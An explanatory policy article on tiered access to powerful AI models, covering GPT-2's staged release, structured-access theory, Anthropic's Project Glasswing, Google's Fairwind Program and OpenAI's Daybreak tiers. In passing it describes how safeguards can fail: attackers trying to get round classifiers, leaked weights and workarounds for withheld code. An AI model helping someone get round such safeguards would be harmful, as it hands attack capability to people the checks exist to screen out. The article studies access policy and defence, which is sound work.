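# Tiered access to powerful AI models and its effect on defensive and safety research

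## What tiered access means and where it came from

Tiered access means giving different groups of users different levels of access to the same AI model or to closely related ones. A few vetted organisations may get a model with few restrictions, professionals who have verified their identity get a partly restricted one, and everyone else gets a version that refuses or reroutes sensitive requests. In 2026 both Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offered their strongest models this way. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for example, Anthropic opened three tiers to security professionals, while it says its public models block most cyber work.

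Tiered access is meant to keep a dangerous capability from attackers while letting defenders use it. In this debate, a defender is anyone who works to protect systems or people, from the maintainer of a small piece of free software to a vaccine researcher. Tiered access is part of a wider strategy called differential access, which shapes access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

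Much of the argument concerns software security, where a vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can abuse, an exploit is code that abuses it, and a patch is a change that removes it. A patch protects nobody until the people who run the software install it. Defenders also write exploits, both to prove that a flaw is real and to test whether a patch has fixed it.

People call a capability dual-use when it can serve both protection and harm. For example, a hospital security engineer, a student, and an employee of the large software vendor that wrote the hospital's patient records system might each give a model the same page of that system's code. All three ask whether the code has a flaw and, if it does, for an exploit that proves it. The vendor's employee wants to fix the product, the engineer wants to know whether to disconnect a server tonight, and the student is learning the trade.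 A thief could send the same request, so the request alone does not show its purpose.

Since the words do not settle the matter, developers rely on indirect evidence. A safeguard classifier is a smaller AI system that scans requests and answers and stops those it rates as risky. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Opus 5.5, one of its public models. When a classifier flags a request, the request usually falls back to a less capable model, and a notice tells the user about the switch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, requests for exploits or for penetration testing (an authorised attack on a system to find its weak points) may fall back to the older Opus 4.8, but anyone can still scan source code for vulnerabilities. In the invented case, Opus 5.5 would probably answer only the first half of the question. Dual-use questions in virology,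 toxicology and molecular design fall back too. The classifiers also cover files, search results and stored memory, so an attached document can trigger one.

A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks. The hospital engineer's blocked exploit counts as one even if the classifier worked as intended, because the classifier responds to the content of a request and has little information about who sent it. Verification is meant to supply that information. The developer checks a user's identity, employer or purpose and then loosens the safeguards for that user. Anthropic runs one such programme for security work and another for the life sciences.

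### Five things a developer can vary

Developers can adjust access in at least five ways, though public discussion tends to treat it as a single setting. Each way affects the three people in the example differently.

The bluntest form of tiered access is a list of who may use a model at all. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that in late 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to selected customers who had already qualified for its tier for advanced security work. Under such a list, the vendor gets an answer, but the engineer and the student can't use the model.

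A developer can also give everyone access and vary the safeguards. In Anthropic's verification programme, all tiers use the same models, but the classifiers block different things in each. Organisations that use its enterprise plan or its API (the interface through which other programs call a model) can apply for any of the three tiers. Individuals such as independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the one called Defense Access. If all three people in the example had accounts, the vendor would receive the flaw and a full exploit, the engineer would receive the flaw and enough help to confirm the patch, and the student's request for an exploit would go to an older model.

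Depth of access is a separate matter of how much of a model a user can see or change. A user might see only its text output, or might be able to inspect its internal states (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), retrain it, or obtain its weights, the parameters that make up the model. An open-weight model gives the deepest access, since anyone can download its weights and run it without the developer's supervision. The vendor might use the developer's servers to retrain a model on its own code, while the engineer sees only text. The student downloads a weaker open-weight model and can use it for anything it is capable of.

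Access also depends on money, because permission to use a model is worth little to someone who cannot pay for enough of it. In the example, the vendor scans its whole product overnight, while the engineer, who has identical permissions, runs out of budget after one module. The student's free account stops after a handful of questions. OpenAI has invited critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to seek subsidised use through its *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but does not promise that applicants will get any. Billing rules can widen these gaps. Anthropic charges for a request that its biology classifiers block before any answer appears, but not for one that its cyber classifiers block in the same way. It says the charge helps disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards and applies only where its false positives are rarest, but a biologist whose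 request is wrongly blocked still pays.

The last dial is country, which can mean a user's location or nationality. OpenAI publishes a list of countries and territories where it supports API access, and it may block accounts that connect from anywhere else. A rule about nationality is much harder to apply. In June 2026, Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of their release to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them, as the Winnipeg Free Press reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). If the hospital is in Ohio and its engineer holds a British passport, the engineer meets the location rule but not the nationality rule, while the American student meets both.

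### From GPT-2 to structured access

Tiered access predates 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release it because it worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It gave the public a much smaller version, with 117 million parameters. In May the company settled on two mechanisms, staged release and sharing with partners. Under staged release, it would publish successively larger versions and study the effects after each. Under partner sharing, selected groups in AI and security research received the two largest versions while the public received one with 345 million parameters. Partner sharing was already a form of tiered access in the present sense, though small and temporary.

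OpenAI acknowledged from the start that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit who would do so first and to give the field time for discussion. By May it judged that training a system comparable to the 345-million-parameter version was well within the reach of many actors. This was one reason it released that version.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported that people surveyed by partners at Cornell University had rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the medium version, 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI had seen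 no strong evidence of actual misuse.

That last finding is hard to interpret because there was no comparison case. Nine months of caution may have prevented some harm, or GPT-2 may never have been good enough to be worth abusing. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once such models were more reliable and coherent. Larger language models had appeared since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Partners did produce research that outsiders could not have done without the model, which is an early and modest point in favour of giving selected people access first.

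OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3 in June 2020, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers send text in and receive text back through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, the models were too large for most people to run, and a hosted service would let the company respond to misuse, whereas nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Access began as a private beta for approved customers and approved uses. Before an application could go live, reviewers asked how open-ended it was and who its end users were. Academics had a separate route. The company had tens of thousands of applicants, started with a very limited number of researchers, and gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so researchers working on other subjects had to wait even if their projects were sound.

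OpenAI removed the waiting list in November 2021. OpenAI (2021) said better safeguards made this possible, including a free content filter, models that followed instructions more reliably, and monitoring for misuse. In terms of the five dials, the company relaxed its control over who could use the model because it had more confidence in its control over how they used it. It kept the restriction by country, offering access only to developers in supported countries.

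In *Structured Access* (2022), the Oxford researcher Toby Shevlane named this arrangement and set out a theory of it. He defines structured access as a controlled interaction between a system and its user, meant to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding the system. Preventing harmful use requires what he calls use controls. Some are built into the software, such as keeping a model from learning a dangerous skill. Others are procedural, such as vetting users, setting rules, monitoring use and limiting the number of queries. He includes tiered access for different types of actors among these procedural controls. Stopping users from escaping the restrictions requires controls on modification and reproduction, because a user who holds the weights can retrain the model until its safeguards are gone.

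Shevlane's argument rests on the fact that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. He compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He argues that handing over only part of the file works badly, because no amount of technical knowledge enables only good uses. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. Its makers published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for that code, which gave them full use of it. Information also spreads, and developers cannot take it back once they have shared it. For these reasons, he does not count GPT-2 as structured access. Its smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless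 tasks, and OpenAI had no control over them once people had downloaded them. He does count GPT-3 as an early example of structured access.

The release of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, soon illustrated his second aim. In 2022 the company first offered the model as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The staged release ended when the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023).

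Shevlane also responds to the objection that his scheme concentrates power in the hands of AI companies. He first says that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and suggests a central organisation that would host models from many developers and decide who may use which capability. He adds that open release spreads power less than its advocates suppose, because it lets people use the technology without giving them any say over how others use it. The first reply depends on institutions that were largely missing when he wrote, and four years later Anthropic and OpenAI were still taking applications for their security tiers themselves. The second seems right as far as it goes, but it does little for the hospital engineer, who lacks a tool and has no wish to control how others use theirs.

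### The trade-off

Every restriction of this kind delays some attackers and some defenders, and its value depends on whether delaying the attackers prevents more harm than delaying the defenders causes. Defenders may be delayed longer. Those outside the upper tier mostly obey the rules and wait until the developer gives them access, while attackers may find a rival's model, an open-weight model, a stolen account or a way round the classifiers.

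Suppose a developer withholds a model from the public for 180 days, and attackers obtain something equivalent after 60. For those first 60 days the selected defenders have a head start, meaning a period in which they hold a capability that attackers lack. If the software vendor uses that time to find and patch flaws, and the hospital installs the patches, the restriction has served its purpose. For the remaining 120 days, attackers have an equivalent model but the hospital engineer does not, so the hospital must rely on the vendor for protection. If attackers instead needed 300 days, the restriction would end 120 days before they could match the model on their own, and the developer might do better to extend it.

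Tiered access affects some attackers more than others. An unskilled criminal may depend entirely on the public version of a model, while an intelligence service may have its own models and lose nothing from the restrictions. The benefit to defenders also varies. A vendor that can ship a patch in a week gains more from a short head start than a hospital that takes months to install one. The disagreement over tiered access is therefore largely about how long attackers actually wait, how many repairs the favoured defenders complete in the meantime, and how much legitimate work stops for everyone else.

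There are four positions on who should get access. Some people would start with a small group of vetted defenders, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, so that they can make the most critical software safer before anyone else gets the model. Others would open the stronger tiers to anyone who can show who they are and what they do, which is the idea behind OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Advocates of general release argue that attackers will soon have equivalent tools anyway, and that restrictions mainly hurt the defenders who are left out. A fourth group thinks the choice is too important to leave to companies and would have a government approve the users of the most powerful models.

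## The case for starting with a small group of vetted defenders

Supporters of starting with a small group argue that a strong model can find flaws in a large body of code much faster than people can confirm them, report them to maintainers, and write and test patches. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some 50 organisations used one of the company's models to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. If a developer gave everyone such a model on the same day, attackers and defenders would start searching at the same time. An attacker would need only one serious flaw that defenders had not yet patched, or whose patch users had not yet installed.

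A few maintainers look after code that an enormous number of people run. For example, billions of devices use wolfSSL, a free library of encryption code. Anthropic reported that its model found a flaw in wolfSSL and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and pass off a fake bank website as the real one. A patch from wolfSSL's maintainers can protect all of those devices, while the hospital engineer in the earlier example can protect one hospital. A developer that gives only a few organisations access to its model therefore gets the most protection by choosing those whose code the most people depend on.

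A hypothetical example shows how much a head start could help. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in a product and the vendor repairs five a week, finishing in 20 weeks. If attackers get the model on the first day, each flaw stays open to them for an average of 10 weeks, for a total of 1,000 flaw-weeks of exposure. If the vendor gets the model 12 weeks earlier, it has already repaired 60 flaws when attackers start looking. The other 40 stay open for an average of four more weeks, or 160 flaw-weeks. The head start covers 60% of the repair time but removes 84% of the exposure, because fewer flaws are open and each is open for less time. In general, if the repairs take T weeks and the head start lasts h weeks, the exposure shrinks to (1 − h/T)² of what it would have been. For a slower vendor that needed 200 weeks to make the same repairs, a 12-week head start would remove only about 12% of the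 exposure.

This calculation assumes that users install patches immediately and that attackers would have found the same flaws the vendor did. The second assumption matters more. If a product has so many flaws that two searches rarely turn up the same ones, an attacker loses little when the vendor fixes 60 of them.

The argument also supports keeping the group small, because each new member increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse access. If the developer starts with defenders of the most widely used software, each later member adds less protection than the one before, and at some point another member adds more risk than protection. Nobody can say exactly where that point lies, and it moves as the first members finish their repairs.

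### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why such a restriction can only be temporary. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that wanted to keep a fixed capability from everyone, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, would have to watch more and more people with less and less success. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

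She concludes that society should make good use of the delay before such capabilities spread, and stop trying to prevent their spread indefinitely. She calls this delay the adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. The buffer starts when the capability can be clearly forecast and ends when it is widely available. It can therefore be longer than a head start, which begins only when selected defenders have a working model.

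Toner thinks better forecasts could start the buffer earlier and limited, targeted restrictions could end it later. She already values the usual lag of months or years between a private frontier model and its openly available equivalents. A restricted first release fits her idea of targeted restrictions, so supporters of starting with a small group can draw on her essay, even though its title opposes nonproliferation.

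Toner's essay also supports them less than it first appears to. Most of the preparation she lists does not require access to a frontier model. Governments could train infrastructure operators to deal with AI-driven attacks, plan how the economy would recover from one, stockpile protective equipment, or expand disease monitoring. On this view, a developer that gives 50 software firms access to its model has used one part of the buffer, and the rest is wasted if nobody else prepares. Toner also admits that the buffer may prove too short. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators could find it extremely hard to change their practices.

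### Choosing who goes first

Toner leaves open which defenders should get a new model first. A 2025 report on differential access in cybersecurity offers developers a procedure for deciding. The developer first rates the model's skill at security work. The report suggests a scale used by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). If a model's scores differ across areas, the developer should use the highest. The developer then rates possible users on maturity, meaning their ability to use the model securely, and criticality, meaning how much others depend on them.

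The ratings point to one of three approaches. If the capabilities are modest, especially if open-weight models already match them, the developer should promote access and may even pay defenders to adopt the tool. If they are stronger, it should manage access by checking who users are and giving some more access than others. It should deny access by default only when a capability is extremely dangerous, for example if it would give poorly resourced hackers the abilities of a state. Even then, a few selected defenders should benefit. The three approaches form a continuum, and developers can mix them.

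For managed access, the report includes a sample scheme with three tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | What they can do | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makers of major operating systems, security vendors, large software suppliers | Use the full model with minimal safeguards, even to automate plainly malicious operations | They can use the model well and guard it, and an attack on them would harm many others |
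| 2 | Smaller infrastructure security vendors, start-ups, security researchers | Write an exploit that proves a flaw, but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target | They are harder to vet and often less secure, and fewer people depend on them |
| 3 | Everyone else | Use a baseline model with safeguards against dual-use security work | None given |

The vendor of the hospital's records system would probably be in the first tier and the hospital's engineer in the third. The hospital is critical, but it ranks low because it lacks the staff and security to handle a powerful model. The scheme therefore gives the least help to some of the organisations that need protection most. Because of this problem, the report treats critical organisations with weak security as a separate category.

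Its four example schemes show other ways to reach them. The first gives many start-ups and established vendors early access and financial incentives to build security products for critical infrastructure. The second authorises many security researchers to use dual-use capabilities, under monitoring, to make open-source software safer. In the third, developers bring together a smaller, trusted group of the most important defenders to remove flaws and improve the detection of attacks. The fourth restricts the model to very few operators, perhaps a government, who carry out realistic test attacks for other organisations. The hospital could then learn where it is weak without using the model itself.

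The same report warns that shutting defenders out altogether could create an "offensive overhang", in which attackers who obtain a comparable model by other means can use it against organisations that had no chance to prepare. Giving a small group access reduces this danger for its members and for the people who use their software. It does not help an organisation that writes its own software and has no access, because no vendor is repairing that code.

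### Project Glasswing

Anthropic adopted a version of this strategy on 7 April 2026, when it announced Project Glasswing. According to Via Satellite's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing for Cybersecurity* (2026), the company acted because it believed the capabilities it had observed in an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could reshape cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the general-purpose model's strength in security to its broader skill with software, since a model that can understand and change complex code can also find and fix the flaws in it. If that is right, Anthropic could not easily have removed the dangerous skill without making the model a worse programmer, so restricting access was more practical.

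The first partners included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model to search their own and open-source code, and many later used it to write patches and check new software before release. Everyone else had access only to Anthropic's public models.

Anthropic monitors what its partners do with the model but does not block their requests, because the group was chosen from vetted defenders. A partner testing its own product has good reason to ask for a working exploit, so a classifier that blocked such requests would nearly always be stopping legitimate work. But monitoring may reveal misuse only after the model has answered, so preventing misuse depends heavily on how well partners protect their own accounts. Anthropic requires each new organisation to meet its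 security requirements before it gets access.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, based in more than 15 countries. Many were vendors whose code other organisations and governments rely on, and the group included industries with little presence in the first round, such as power, water and healthcare. A successful attack on the code of any of the new partners could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is close to the 2025 report's test of criticality, and the security requirements serve the same purpose as its test of maturity.

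Anthropic expected the advantage to last 6 to 12 months. By then, it thought, many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview and might release them without safeguards against misuse. It planned to use that time to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. For defenders outside the group, it offered Claude Security, a product built on its public models that scans code and suggests patches. Trusted security teams could also ask for the search tools it had developed for its partners.

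The company did not want to limit Mythos-level capabilities to the group permanently. It said on 2 June that it was holding back a general release because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse. Such safeguards would also have to be precise, because security skills can be used for both attack and defense.

Later that month Anthropic released one model in two forms. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and the public got Fable 5, which had strong ones. In April, partners had a model that nobody else could use. With Fable 5, the public could use the same underlying model as the partners for ordinary work, and the partners' only remaining advantage was on sensitive requests that Fable 5 would not answer. This makes the restriction less of a burden on people whose work has nothing to do with security. However,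 attackers can also use the public version and try to get around its safeguards, which they could not do when only partners had access.

The US government's export control directive took both models offline within days, so the first trial of the split was very short. Anthropic kept the design, however, and planned to make the small group part of a larger system. On 6 October, six months after Glasswing launched, it announced that its expanded verification programme would include a successor model, Mythos 5.1, and that Glasswing members would move into the programme's Specialized Access tier (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

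### Google's restricted releases

Google began with specialised models. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it would offer 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model trained to find and patch flaws, only to governments and trusted partners. In September, Google expanded this pilot into the Fairwind Program, with a newer model. Four Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that early access gives trusted defenders an "adaptation window", a phrase very close to Toner's, in which to strengthen their systems. Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology platforms got access first. Google already had more than 650 partners, over three times as many as Glasswing had after its June expansion, so its group was small only in a relative sense.

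The rules partly make up for that size. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google examines each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may carry out dual-use tasks such as analysing malware or simulating an authorised attack, but only for defence or academic research. They must limit access to their internal security teams, track how those employees use the model, and not share or resell access.

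Google took the same approach with its flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced the model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) as a tool for coding, office work and cyber defence. It went first to cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program, and Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that these defenders and Google's internal teams would get a version without cyber guardrails. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* describes the first users as a small batch of testers, trusted partners and people doing government work. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models.

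Google delayed the public release to give defenders early access to the model and to adjust its safeguards using their feedback. Tulsee Doshi, who leads product work on Gemini, told CNBC that starting this way gave the company "more confidence", according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. The feedback would be useful even if the defenders repaired nothing during the restricted phase, since a company can learn from a small trial whether its safeguards work.

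The restricted phase lasted only two weeks. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, though people on Google's free plan still had to wait. Defenders can find many flaws in two weeks, but they can seldom repair them and get the patches installed in that time. In the invented example above, a two-week head start on a 20-week job would remove 19% of the exposure. Defenders gain a more lasting advantage from having a different version of the model. The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that vetted defenders in the Fairwind Program get a version of Argon with specialised security capabilities, and that Google planned to admit hundreds of new partners. Argon thus ended up much like Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with a public version and a more capable one for defenders.

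### The costs of a small group

Supporters accept that starting with a small group delays the benefits for everyone else. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, or at most one for every thousand in need. Restricting a general-purpose model also delays work unrelated to security. Google also promoted Argon for legal, financial and scientific tasks, and people who wanted it for those tasks had to wait while cyber defenders tried it. According to the 2025 report, independent researchers and small security firms may have the skills to contribute but lack the institutional backing to be chosen. When they are left out, the group misses flaws they would have found.

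Outsiders also have difficulty checking a developer's claims about a model they cannot use. Google said that Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, one that exposed sensitive personal information and that earlier frontier models had missed. Help Net Security pointed out that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it. There can be a good reason to withhold the name, since identifying a product with an open flaw tells attackers where to look. But without it, hospitals cannot find out whether they run the software, and other researchers cannot test whether older models miss the flaw. Partners are better placed to check a developer's claims. JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, Pat Opet, promised a "rigorous, independent approach" when the bank joined Glasswing, ASIS International reported. However, he made that promise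 in Anthropic's own announcement, and outsiders learn only what the bank and Anthropic choose to publish.

Finally, the 2025 report acknowledges that both managed access and denial by default could widen the gap between well-funded organisations and those with few resources. It singles out water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities, which attackers already target and which often cannot afford even basic security tools. It proposes giving access to suppliers and security companies whose work protects such organisations indirectly. This can help with flaws in a product that many hospitals buy, but not with a badly configured server or a program that one hospital wrote for itself. The hospital also has no say in which products the vendor repairs first. Anthropic's answer is to keep expanding the group, next adding more infrastructure providers, open-source maintainers and safety testers.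 Each expansion narrows the gap but also gives more people access to a capability that the restriction was meant to contain.

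## The case for wide access with identity checks

The hospital engineer from the earlier example will never be on a developer's hand-picked list of 50 or 200 organisations, but may be the only person who can find a flaw in a program the hospital wrote for itself. Supporters of wide access would keep attackers out by requiring strong proof of identity and occupation instead of limiting access to a short list.

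OpenAI took this position on 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

Choosing users by hand is impractical, partly because there are too many applicants. Anthropic itself expected hundreds of thousands of defenders to need such tools, and a team that reviewed 20 applicants every working day would need about 40 years to get through 200,000. OpenAI therefore wants clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, that software can increasingly apply on its own. A developer also knows too little to choose well. It can see that Microsoft is important, but it can't see that an intensive care ward in Ohio depends on one badly configured server.

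Whether a company should choose which defenders get access to its model is a question of fairness. Its choice also determines who stays exposed to attack, and the people it leaves out have no say. If the company instead publishes a test for access that anyone may try to pass, it does not have to rank hospitals against banks.

Even an imperfect identity check can greatly reduce the share of criminals among the people who get access. Suppose one in every 100 people who ask for an exploit is a criminal, and a check turns away 90% of the criminals and 5% of everyone else. Only about one in 940 of the people it admits is a criminal. The developer can then answer requests that it would have to refuse from anonymous users. OpenAI similarly argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

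Attackers may also get similar models elsewhere. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026), OpenAI said it expected many providers to offer models with strong security skills soon, some with open weights, and wanted its own models to strengthen defence from the outset.

OpenAI's April 2026 action plan calls the policy "controlled acceleration", TechInformed reported. The plan rejects both unrestricted release and limiting access to a few selected organisations. Its five parts cover access for defenders, coordination between government and industry, the security of the models, visibility into how customers use them, and consumer protection. Users of more permissive models take on more duties, including legal attestations, basic security commitments and reporting abuse. The easy check opens only the lower tier, so users do not all get the same access.

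### How Trusted Access for Cyber grew

OpenAI launched the programme on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to The Machine Herald (2026), it had three levels: ordinary users, with classifiers monitoring their requests; users who had verified their identity; and an invitation-only group. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that users verified their identity by submitting a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed.

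In April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI first gave this model to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The participants it named two days later in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) were mostly large banks and technology or security companies, including JPMorgan Chase, which had also joined Glasswing. The programme's top tier therefore started with much the same kind of member as Glasswing, despite the programme's wider access.

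GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. OpenAI advised most defenders to use GPT-5.5 with the looser safeguards available to verified users.

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates. Blue loosened the safeguards on general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had at first offered only to customers approved by the US government. Red added specialised models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more permissive and more skilled at some tasks.

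Defenders who need help with advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login, gain almost nothing from Blue access. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of such requests with public safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. With Red access, GPT-5.5-Cyber responded to 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test itself and chose requests harder than the everyday defensive work Blue is for.

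GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, widened the difference. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives Astra the company's highest cyber risk rating, Critical, which means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI trained it to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The same day, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

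In November, OpenAI gave selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that also has a Critical rating. It opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer at the same time and planned to do the same with GPT-6 Cyber within weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. In late November, GPT-6 Cyber still required separate approval.

By then Blue loosened the safeguards on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on Astra or on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI said it was working to give Blue users looser safeguards on Astra too. In August it had described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but by November individuals could apply only for Blue. A researcher with a verified identity but no company therefore faced the same safeguards on Astra as the general public.

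### One task at three levels

In May OpenAI showed how each of its three access levels at the time handled the same task (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026)). A user asks for code that exploits a published flaw, to check that a patch works. With public safeguards, the system either flags the conversation or refuses to write the exploit and offers safer help, such as a way to tell whether a program is an affected version. For a verified user, the same model writes the exploit, a practice target to run it against, and instructions.

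The user then asks for an attack on a live server. The verified user's GPT-5.5 declines and suggests ways to check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack, and in OpenAI's demonstration it used the attack to take control of a test service.

The middle and top levels differ less than they appear to in the demonstration. A verified user already has working exploit code and can run it by hand against a stranger's server. The user lacks only a model that will carry out the attack, and that lack matters most to people with little skill or many targets. The flaw in the example was also already public, so the exploit code helps an attacker less than code for an unreported flaw would.

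### What a user must show

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and verify their identity. They must also register a physical security key, a small device that proves at each login that its holder is present. While these protections are on, nobody can sign in to the account with a password or a code sent by email or text. A person who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

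Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval. OpenAI also weighs the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more broadly, so it has brought back some of the central judgement it called impractical in April. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and planned work. Red requires separate approval and stronger verification, and customers cannot get it just by signing a contract. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must also come from approved network addresses.

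Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not lend or resell their access. In May the safeguards for verified users still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. Daybreak also stays off after approval until someone turns it on, so a company can limit it to its security team.

Some customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their requests or the model's replies. This suits a bank or security firm whose requests describe unpatched flaws, but it leaves the developer with no records to check for misuse. OpenAI warned in April that such customers might face limits on its most permissive models, particularly if they came through another company's platform, where OpenAI can see less about who is using the model and why. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention.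 A project with zero data retention can use GPT-6 Cyber through the API only after setting up an additional safeguard called Private Safety Processing.

### Anthropic's verification programme

Anthropic reached a similar design from the opposite starting point. In April 2026, the month it launched Glasswing, it also had an application form for people whose legitimate security work was blocked by its public models, though customers with zero data retention could not apply (Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*). By July this had become a free programme with a single level, covering only Opus and Sonnet models. API customers with zero data retention could now join by setting up a separate workspace that kept records (Anthropic). The three tiers introduced in October added the Mythos models.

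Around the start of December the two companies' tiers compared as follows.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Models with looser safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting reported flaws, checking patches | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Blue's models, Astra and newer general models, GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
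| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and confirming flaws | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Same as Defense Access |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Same as Defense Access |

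A lone researcher who passes Anthropic's check can use its Mythos models with looser safeguards, while OpenAI's check loosens safeguards for the same person only on models below Astra. By this measure, Anthropic now offers individuals more than OpenAI does, even though Anthropic began by limiting access to a small group and OpenAI argued against doing so. But this compares only which models are available, not how many requests each tier answers, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work in every tier.

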